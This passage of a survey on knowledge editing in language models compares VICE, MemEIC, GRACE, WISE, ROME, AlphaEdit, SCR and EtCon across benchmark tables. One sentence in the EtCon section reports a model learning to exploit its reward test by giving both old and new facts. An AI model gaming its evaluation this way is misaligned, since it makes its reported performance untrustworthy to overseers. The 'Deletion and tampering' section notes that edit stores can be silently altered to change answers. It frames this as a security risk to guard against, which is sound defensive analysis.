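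With one VLKEB edit in memory, VICE on LLaVA-1.5 left 99.98% of answers about unrelated pictures unchanged. SERAC, which matches text, preserved 1.9% on the same model. Storing more edits did little harm. With 1,000 edits in memory on MMEdit's question-answering task, VICE preserved 98% of answers about unrelated pictures and gave the edited answer for 97% of new pictures.

The trained network mattered more as the memory grew. When VICE used raw CLIP features instead, its locality on unrelated pictures fell from 85% with one edit to 76% with 1,000. Removing the picture summaries barely affected locality, but it cut success on the edited questions from 100% to 75% and on rewordings from 88% to 46%. So the network helps prevent edits from affecting unrelated questions, and the summaries and demonstrations help the model use an edit where it applies.

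VICE still faces the usual trade-off between a wide and a narrow gate. With the threshold lowered to 0.50, the model gave the edited answer for 98.4% of new pictures but preserved only 75.0% of its answers about unrelated ones. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cut success on new pictures to 65.3%. VICE also trains a separate network for each dataset, so its scores don't show how well a network would work on kinds of pictures it wasn't trained on.

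### MemEIC: when a question needs both kinds of edit

A user might correct the identity of a person in a photograph one day, correct a fact about that person on another, and then ask a question that depends on both corrections. *MemEIC* (Seong, Park and colleagues, 2025) extended VLKEB to test such questions. In one example, a visual edit changes the identity of the person in a photograph from Boris Johnson to Donald Trump, and a textual edit changes Trump from the 45th president to the 47th. The combined question is "What position did the person in the photo recently assume?"

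Their measure, compositional reliability, is the share of such questions that get the textual edit's new answer. With $i_e$ for the edited picture, $x_c$ for the combined question and $y_t$ for that answer,

$$\mathrm{CompRel} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f_e(i_e, x_c) = y_t\}\right]$$

MemEIC handles the question in stages. GPT-4o first splits it into a visual part ("Who is in the photo?") and a textual part about that person's position. MemEIC searches a separate memory for each. For the visual part, it scores a stored picture $I_j$ and its question $q_j$ against the new picture $I$ and question $q$ by averaging two cosine similarities:

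$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(\phi_v(I), \phi_v(I_j)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(\phi_t(q), \phi_t(q_j)\big)$$

Here $\phi_v$ is CLIP's image encoder and $\phi_t$ is a text encoder. The first search retrieves the name "Donald Trump", which fills the gap in the textual part, so the second search is for a fact about Trump. This is the same idea as MeLLo's chain of sub-questions, with a picture at the first hop. MemEIC puts both retrieved edits in the prompt.

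In addition to using the prompt, MemEIC trains two adapters, small sets of extra weights beside the frozen model, one on the visual edits and one on the textual edits. A third set, the connector, adjusts the model's attention when a question needs both adapters, so that information from one can affect the other. Seong and colleagues train the connector beforehand on a mixture of right and wrong retrieved evidence, which is meant to keep the model from relying too much on the memory. Because each edit also changes an adapter, deleting an edit's entry from the memory would no longer remove the edit completely.

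In a sequence of 500 edits to LLaVA-1.5, with each edit tested up to 100 edits later, MemEIC averaged 98.9% on visual edits, 92.5% on textual edits and 80.6% on combined questions. The best competitor on combined questions, a single adapter for all edits, averaged 62.1%. WISE averaged about 48%, and Seong and colleagues say that its gate depends mainly on text. They left out IKE, the editor that had done best on portability in VLKEB, for the same reason Huang and colleagues did.

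Searching with pictures accounts for a large part of the improvement. In a test on VLKEB with the memory alone, Seong and colleagues compared searches with and without the picture:

| System | Edited question | Rephrasings | New pictures | Unrelated images | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 75.0 | 45.2 | 75.3 | 1.9 | 38.5 |
| MemEIC's memory, text search | 48.0 | 50.7 | 48.2 | 4.0 | 45.1 |
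| MemEIC's memory, text and picture search | 96.5 | 93.4 | 79.9 | 57.1 | 62.1 |

Even with the image, the memory changed more than 40% of answers about unrelated images. After visual edits, 80.9% of text-only answers stayed the same when the two kinds of edit were kept in separate adapters, compared with 63.2% for one adapter of the same total size. But both designs preserved less than 13% of answers about unrelated images. MemEIC's high scores for applying edits therefore don't show that it preserves answers about unrelated images.

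To study the connector, Seong and colleagues assumed that the memory always returned the right edits:

| System | Combined questions, tested at once | Tested 100 edits later |
|---|---|---|
| Two adapters and retrieved edits | 78.2 | 63.4 |
| The same with the connector | 99.2 | 97.0 |

Without adapters, the base model scored 64.9% even though its prompt contained both correct edits. Seong and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the retrieved facts and the model's older knowledge. The connector nearly eliminated the errors, but only with perfect retrieval, so the 80.6% average better indicates how a working system would perform.

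Compositional reliability has the same weakness as Huang and colleagues' follow-up experiment. The expected answer is in the textual edit, so a model with that edit in its prompt could copy "47th president" without connecting the photograph to Trump. Asking the same question about a photograph of someone else, with the same edits in the prompt, would show whether the model had used the picture.

### Edits that work on one picture but not the next

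An editor can pass the test on the edited picture and still get the edit's scope wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, measured how often this happens. They applied a stream of edits to LLaVA-1.5 and kept only those that worked perfectly on the original picture and question. They then tested rewordings, new pictures and unrelated inputs:

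| What happened to the successful edits | Share |
|---|---|
| Carried over to related inputs and left others alone | 62.2% |
| Failed to carry over to related inputs | 28.6% |
| Affected unrelated inputs | 7.2% |
| Both failures | 2.0% |

More than a third of the apparently successful edits therefore had the wrong scope. The exact shares depend on the minimum scores required, which were 0.8 on both rewordings and new pictures and 0.95 on both kinds of locality. The locality test compares the model with its state just before the latest edit, so it would miss damage that built up slowly over many edits.

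Li and colleagues used M-ORE, which changes the model's weights, so the shares don't apply directly to stored edits. The text-matching versions of SERAC and IKE had nearly the opposite problem, because they easily carried edits over to new pictures but also applied them to unrelated ones. Li and colleagues' own editor, ScopeEdit, also changes weights. It splits each update into a part that stores the correction and a part that spreads it between pictures and text, and uses the second part only when the visual and textual evidence agree. They report that this improves the balance between carrying edits over and protecting unrelated answers. For stored edits, they point to MSCKE, which gives SERAC a scope classifier that uses both the picture and the question.

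A new picture can also differ from the edited one in ways that shouldn't matter. To test this, the team behind VICE used 500 photographs of birds that a model had wrongly classified as water birds or land birds. After correcting each one, they tested another photograph of the same species, sometimes with a different background. They scored each combination of bird and background separately:

| Editor | All new photographs | Worst combination | New photographs with the background removed |
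|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.2 | 60.9 | 87.8 |
| LiveEdit | 83.8 | 67.7 | 92.4 |
| VICE | 93.4 | 88.7 | 89.0 |

LiveEdit, a 2025 editor that adds a small set of weights for each edit, did worst on land birds photographed against water, as expected if the background had become part of the edit. Removing the background raised LiveEdit's score by almost 9 points. Fine-tuning did worst on water birds against water, where the background should have helped, so it can't simply have learned to match birds to their backgrounds.

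VICE was much steadier, possibly because its demonstrations describe the bird separately from the scenery. Its score still fell by 4.4 points when the background was removed, so it may have relied partly on the scenery.

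## Stored edits compared with changed weights

For a single correction, changing the weights can work as well as storing the edit. When hundreds of corrections arrive one after another, most weight editors ruin the model, while storing the edits as text leaves it intact. But GRACE and WISE, the two best-known gated editors, store their edits and still often fail when the prompt changes. At least one recent weight editor has also remained usable after 3,000 edits.

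### The case for each

A model with changed weights needs no retriever, no extra room in its prompt and no store that grows with every correction. Ideally, the model could also use the new fact in its reasoning, even for a question that mentions neither the subject nor the relation, where a search of the stored edits would probably find nothing.

That last advantage would be the most valuable, but it has the weakest evidence. Weight editors have done badly on MQuAKE, and writing a fact into more layers makes edits much less specific. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, using ROME on six layers of GPT-J instead of one raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 16.1% to 31.6%, but cut specificity on CounterFact from 76.3% to 17.0%.

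He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, argue that adding a few facts doesn't justify changing weights that hold the rest of the model's knowledge. If edits are stored separately, a question that triggers none of them gets the same answer as before. An engineer can also read the stored edits and remove bad ones. These benefits depend on the system choosing the right edit, since a wrong match produces a confident wrong answer.

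Avoiding a lookup saves little time. He and colleagues measured about 1.64 seconds per answer from Llama-2-7B after editing with ROME, which needs no lookup, compared with 1.65 with GRACE and 1.70 with WISE.

### CounterFact and zsRE

Singh ran both families of editor on the same datasets in 2026. Like ROME and MEMIT, AlphaEdit changes the model's weights, but it restricts each change to directions that should leave a sample of other knowledge unaffected. The table gives the combined scores, where 1 is perfect:

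| Dataset | Base model | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | WISE | GRACE | RAG | INLAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 0.797 | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.703 | 0.000 | 0.546 | 0.893 |
| CounterFact | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.777 | – | – | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.526 | 0.894 |
| CounterFact | Mistral-7B | 0.340 | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.573 | 0.000 | – | 0.900 |
| zsRE | GPT-J | 0.937 | 0.650 | 0.670 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.876 | 1.000 |
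| zsRE | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.975 | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.999 | 0.056 | 0.870 | 0.996–1.000 |
| zsRE | Mistral-7B | 0.702 | 0.718 | 0.695 | 0.957 | 0.009 | – | 1.000 |

INLAY or WISE, which both keep edits outside the original weights, came first in every row. But ROME, which changes the weights, beat RAG in all four comparisons. RAG changed the answers to neighbouring questions and got fewer than half of CounterFact's paraphrases right. On RippleEdits the order was reversed, with RAG first.

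Two CounterFact cells for Qwen are empty because Singh reports only a different kind of score for them. MEMIT and AlphaEdit reached 100% on the edited wording and 98% on paraphrases, but only on the lenient test that compares two probabilities.

The table also doesn't reliably show which weight editor is best. Singh separately tested 147 CounterFact edits on GPT-J and scored the model's written answers. AlphaEdit succeeded on 89.1% of edits, while ROME and MEMIT each succeeded on 83.7%. In the larger run behind the table, AlphaEdit succeeded on the edited wording 46.8% of the time, ROME 98.8% and MEMIT 45.8%. The rankings may differ because the two tests were scored differently.

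In these runs, INLAY's memory held only one edit at a time and ROME started from unedited weights each time, so the results show how both approaches perform before edits accumulate.

### Single edits in realistic prompts

Under free generation, weight editors did much better than the gated editors. Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited Llama-2-7B only on questions it had got wrong. After one edit at a time, the share of right answers was:

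| Editor | What it changes | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M, a restricted form of fine-tuning | Weights | 61.1% |
| ROME | Weights | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | Weights | 55.2% |
| MEND | Weights | 33.3% |
| WISE | Side memory | 21.6% |
| GRACE | Codebook | 1.2% |

Much of GRACE's failure comes from the task instruction that the test places before each question. In a controlled test on Llama-3-8B, with answers cut to the length of the correct one, adding an instruction lowered GRACE's success from 99.2% to 0.3%. WISE fell from 70.0% to 48.2%, and ROME from 95.4% to 78.3%. The instruction presumably moves the question's activation outside GRACE's radius, so the gate no longer matches the question to its stored edit. A similar mismatch could explain GRACE's zeros in Singh's table.

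These results are evidence against matching edits by activation, but they provide little evidence about storing edits as text. Yang and colleagues accept that methods which put edits in the prompt may answer questions better.

### Correcting errors the model really makes

Another weakness of older datasets is that the model may already know the "new" answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* that an unedited Llama-2-7B already answered 37.5% of zsRE correctly and 61.4% of WikiBio, a dataset of biographies. A high score after editing therefore partly reflects what the model knew before.

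HalluEditBench contains only verified errors. It was built by putting questions based on Wikidata facts to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and keeping about 2,000 wrong answers from each model. The study tested five methods that train or rewrite weights, along with GRACE and a plain prompt containing the new fact.

GRACE and the prompt corrected the most errors. FT-M had scored almost 100% on the older datasets, but it corrected only about 60% of the errors on Llama-2 and Mistral. GRACE ranks first only when the test repeats the exact question used for the edit. On rephrased, reversed, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, GRACE left the models less accurate than before editing, and only the prompt clearly improved accuracy.

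On chains of two to six facts, even the prompt helped only slightly, and most other methods did worse than no editing. Huang, Chen and colleagues also asked about other facts about the edited subject. On Llama-3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and the prompt changed more than 60% of those answers. GRACE's result is surprising because it preserved nearly all such answers in other tests. Its gate must have opened for the wrong questions here, though the paper doesn't establish why.

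Weight editing did better in one test, in which the researchers challenged each corrected answer for up to ten turns with messages such as "Your answer to the original question is wrong." On Llama-3 and Mistral, models edited with ROME or MEMIT kept affirming the new fact at almost the same rate throughout, while GRACE and the prompt were less robust. On Llama-2, robustness fell quickly with every method. The score is the share of "Yes" replies, so a model that tends to say yes would also look robust.

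### What repeated editing does to the weights

ROME damages a model after very few edits. When Singh and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL, the model had lost every earlier edit by the 25th, and its locality had fallen to zero. They found that the edited layers drift further from their original values with each edit. On Llama-3.1-8B, ten ROME edits reduced locality to 9.6%.

Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT worked best when it applied all the edits at once. When they applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one by one, the model answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. In a smaller experiment with five batches of 20, each new batch damaged the earlier ones, and later batches were also less successful. Singh saw no such decline for MEMIT on GPT-J, so the point at which MEMIT collapses varies with the model and the test.

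He and colleagues' alternative is Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which stores facts as text and needs no training:

1. A retriever finds the stored facts closest to the question.
2. The base model picks the fact that matches what the question asks, or replies that none is relevant.
3. If it picked a fact, the model answers with that fact in its prompt. Otherwise it answers from its own knowledge.

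They compared SCR with ten editors after applying every edit in two datasets, 839 in WikiData-counterfact and 1,301 in zsRE. An answer counted as right if the expected words appeared in the first 30 tokens. The results on Llama-3.1-8B include:

| Dataset | Editor | Edited wording | Rephrasings | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData | AlphaEdit | 58.5 | 42.4 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
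| WikiData | WISE | 1.9 | 2.4 | 88.7 | 6.4 |
| WikiData | GRACE | 95.4 | 0.1 | 98.4 | 8.0 |
| WikiData | SCR | 92.4 | 83.6 | 98.0 | 35.3 |
| zsRE | AlphaEdit | 77.3 | 65.2 | 76.4 | 13.7 |
| zsRE | WISE | 13.6 | 13.2 | 91.5 | 6.2 |
| zsRE | GRACE | 97.4 | 3.7 | 100 | 7.7 |
| zsRE | SCR | 78.9 | 66.6 | 98.7 | 41.3 |

ROME scored below 2% on every measure. On zsRE, AlphaEdit nearly matched SCR on edits and rephrasings and differed from it mainly in locality and portability. On Llama-2, AlphaEdit scored zero on every measure, which He and colleagues attribute to settings tuned for Llama 3. The zeros are therefore partly due to set-up, but anyone applying AlphaEdit to a new model would face the same tuning problem.

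SCR's locality results bear on which component should decide whether an edit applies. The locality questions concern the edited subject but a different relation, so they are hard to reject by similarity alone. Without a trained classifier, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters preserved 94% to 99.5% of the answers they originally got right. Small models given an edit and a question together often apply the edit too widely, so checking relevance in a separate step may help a good deal. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that step, because none of the ten competing methods put retrieved text in the prompt.

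The portability scores may be too low. In one of the paper's examples, an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, but the expected answer for "Di Caprio" is still "USA". If the dataset contains many labels like this, systems lose points for following the edit.

### Searching a growing memory

Storing edits as text avoids damaging the model's weights, but the memory takes longer to search as it grows. *ALEX* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a retriever that can replace the one in systems such as MeLLo and PokeMQA. It sorts the edits into clusters beforehand, and a language model writes several questions that each edit could answer.

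For a new question $q$, ALEX first compares $q$ with the centre of each cluster. It keeps clusters whose similarity is at least one standard deviation above the average, up to a maximum of three. It then scores each edit $e$ in those clusters:

$$\Psi(e) = 0.5\cos\big(\phi(q), \phi(e)\big) + 0.5\max_{h \in H(e)} \cos\big(\phi(q), \phi(h)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the embedding and $H(e)$ is the set of questions written for the edit. The second term helps when a user's wording is closer to one of those questions than to the stored statement.

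With 12 clusters, ALEX reduced the average number of edits searched from 2,764 to 368 on the corrected MQuAKE subset. It also raised PokeMQA's accuracy with a DeepSeek model from 45.0% to 53.5%.

The saving in work is probably smaller than 87%, because ALEX also compares the new question with the questions written for each edit. With five per edit, 368 edits would need 2,208 comparisons. The number of clusters also has to grow with the memory. If ALEX searches $m$ of $K$ equal clusters in a memory of $N$ edits, it examines about

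$$K + \frac{mN}{K}$$

cluster centres and edits. The reported figures imply that $m$ is about 1.6. At that rate, a million edits in 12 clusters would still mean examining about 133,000 items, while 1,265 clusters would reduce this to about 2,500.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues report the number of candidates searched rather than the search time, and they have not yet compared ALEX with Faiss, an optimised library for searching embeddings. Comparing one embedding with a few thousand others takes far less time than generating an answer. Clustering would save much more time with SERAC's cross-attention classifier, which is slower.

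### Moving supplied facts into the weights

Some methods use a model's ability to follow a fact in its prompt to train its weights. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, train a model to answer without the fact in its prompt as it would with it. If $q$ is the question and $c$ a passage stating the new fact, the loss is

$$L = L_{FT} + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(x \mid c, q)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x \mid q)\big)$$

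The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss for the new answer. The second measures how much the model's outputs with and without the passage differ. Each training step treats the output with the passage as a fixed target and moves the output without the passage towards it. The updated model then produces a new target for the next step.

On a dataset of recent facts, In-Context Editing raised Llama-2-7B's success to 100%, with 61.0% portability and 46.4% locality. FT-M came close, with 100%, 59.3% and 41.5% on the same measures, while ROME scored 97.3%, 36.6% and 30.4%. On zsRE, removing both the passage and the moving target lowered portability by less than 2 points and raised locality by almost 9, so the passage seems to add little on these measures.

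Qi and colleagues also applied more than 1,200 edits in succession, and their method could still add new ones. They tested each edit only right after making it, so the experiment doesn't show how many earlier edits the model retained.

*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model in two stages. In the first, the model writes a chain of reasoning for the edited question, and the researchers replace its final answer with the new one. Training on this text changes only selected feed-forward layers, and it stops raising a token's probability once that reaches 1.6 times its value before the edit.

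The second stage uses GRPO, as MO-IKE does, to favour complete answers that are correct, tidy and consistent. Without the tidiness reward, the model learned to exploit the test by giving both the old and the new fact.

After 1,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, with another language model as judge, the scores were:

| Editor | zsRE: edited | zsRE: rephrased | zsRE: unrelated | CounterFact: edited | CounterFact: rephrased | CounterFact: unrelated |
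|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.8 | 2.4 | 38.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 31.8 |
| FT-M | 16.6 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 27.9 | 18.6 | 10.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7 | 14.0 | 6.3 | 61.0 | 43.8 | 16.1 |
| WISE | 4.3 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 31.3 |
| GRACE | 5.5 | 3.9 | 37.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 32.1 |
| EtCon | 73.5 | 63.1 | 30.2 | 67.1 | 53.4 | 24.2 |

EtCon needs both of its stages, although nearly all of its success comes from the second. The first stage, an edit, reached only 3.3% on CounterFact by itself. The second stage, reinforcement learning, raised success on zsRE only from 2.8% to 5.2% without a prior edit, probably because the model has to produce the new answer occasionally before the reward can reinforce it.

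EtCon declined slowly as edits accumulated. After 3,000 zsRE edits, it still answered 58.2% of the edited questions and 48.7% of the rephrasings correctly. AlphaEdit, by contrast, damaged Qwen2.5-7B so badly in a run on QAEdit that the model's score on C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 79.5% to 23.0%, about what guessing would give. The second stage couldn't repair the damage.

EtCon is strong evidence that a model's weights can be edited repeatedly without the model collapsing. The edited model still lost some unrelated knowledge, and it answered only 24.2% of two-hop MQuAKE questions correctly. Li, Wang and colleagues compared EtCon with GRACE and WISE, but not with a system that retrieves text. SCR's zsRE scores on a similar Llama model are slightly higher than EtCon's, but the two were scored too differently to rank.

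### Deletion and tampering

Deleting a row from a store like INLAY's removes the edit completely. Singh notes that no current method offers a comparable guarantee for a fact already in the weights. An engineer could save each weight change and subtract it later, but any edits made after it would have been calculated with that change in place.

Deleting a row from the store removes that edit but doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still output the fact if it also learned it in training. Deleting rows can therefore help an organisation honour a request to delete personal data that was added through an edit, but not data the model learned in training.

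Because a store is easy to change, it is also a security risk: anyone who can write to it can change the system's answers. Adding a row takes milliseconds and leaves the model's files untouched, so checking those files wouldn't reveal the change. Singh recommends protecting the store as carefully as the weights and warns that changes are easy to hide if nobody logs them. A reviewer can at least read every entry in a text store, whereas a list of altered weights doesn't show which fact someone changed.

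### The models behind the evidence

These comparisons used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and none used a 2026 frontier model. ROME and EtCon need access to the weights, which outside researchers don't have for closed models.

The results from small models don't show what would happen at larger scale. SCR's success on the edited WikiData questions rose from 52.3% with Llama-2-7B to 92.4% with Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that better models use retrieved facts more effectively. On zsRE, however, its success was about 79% with both models.
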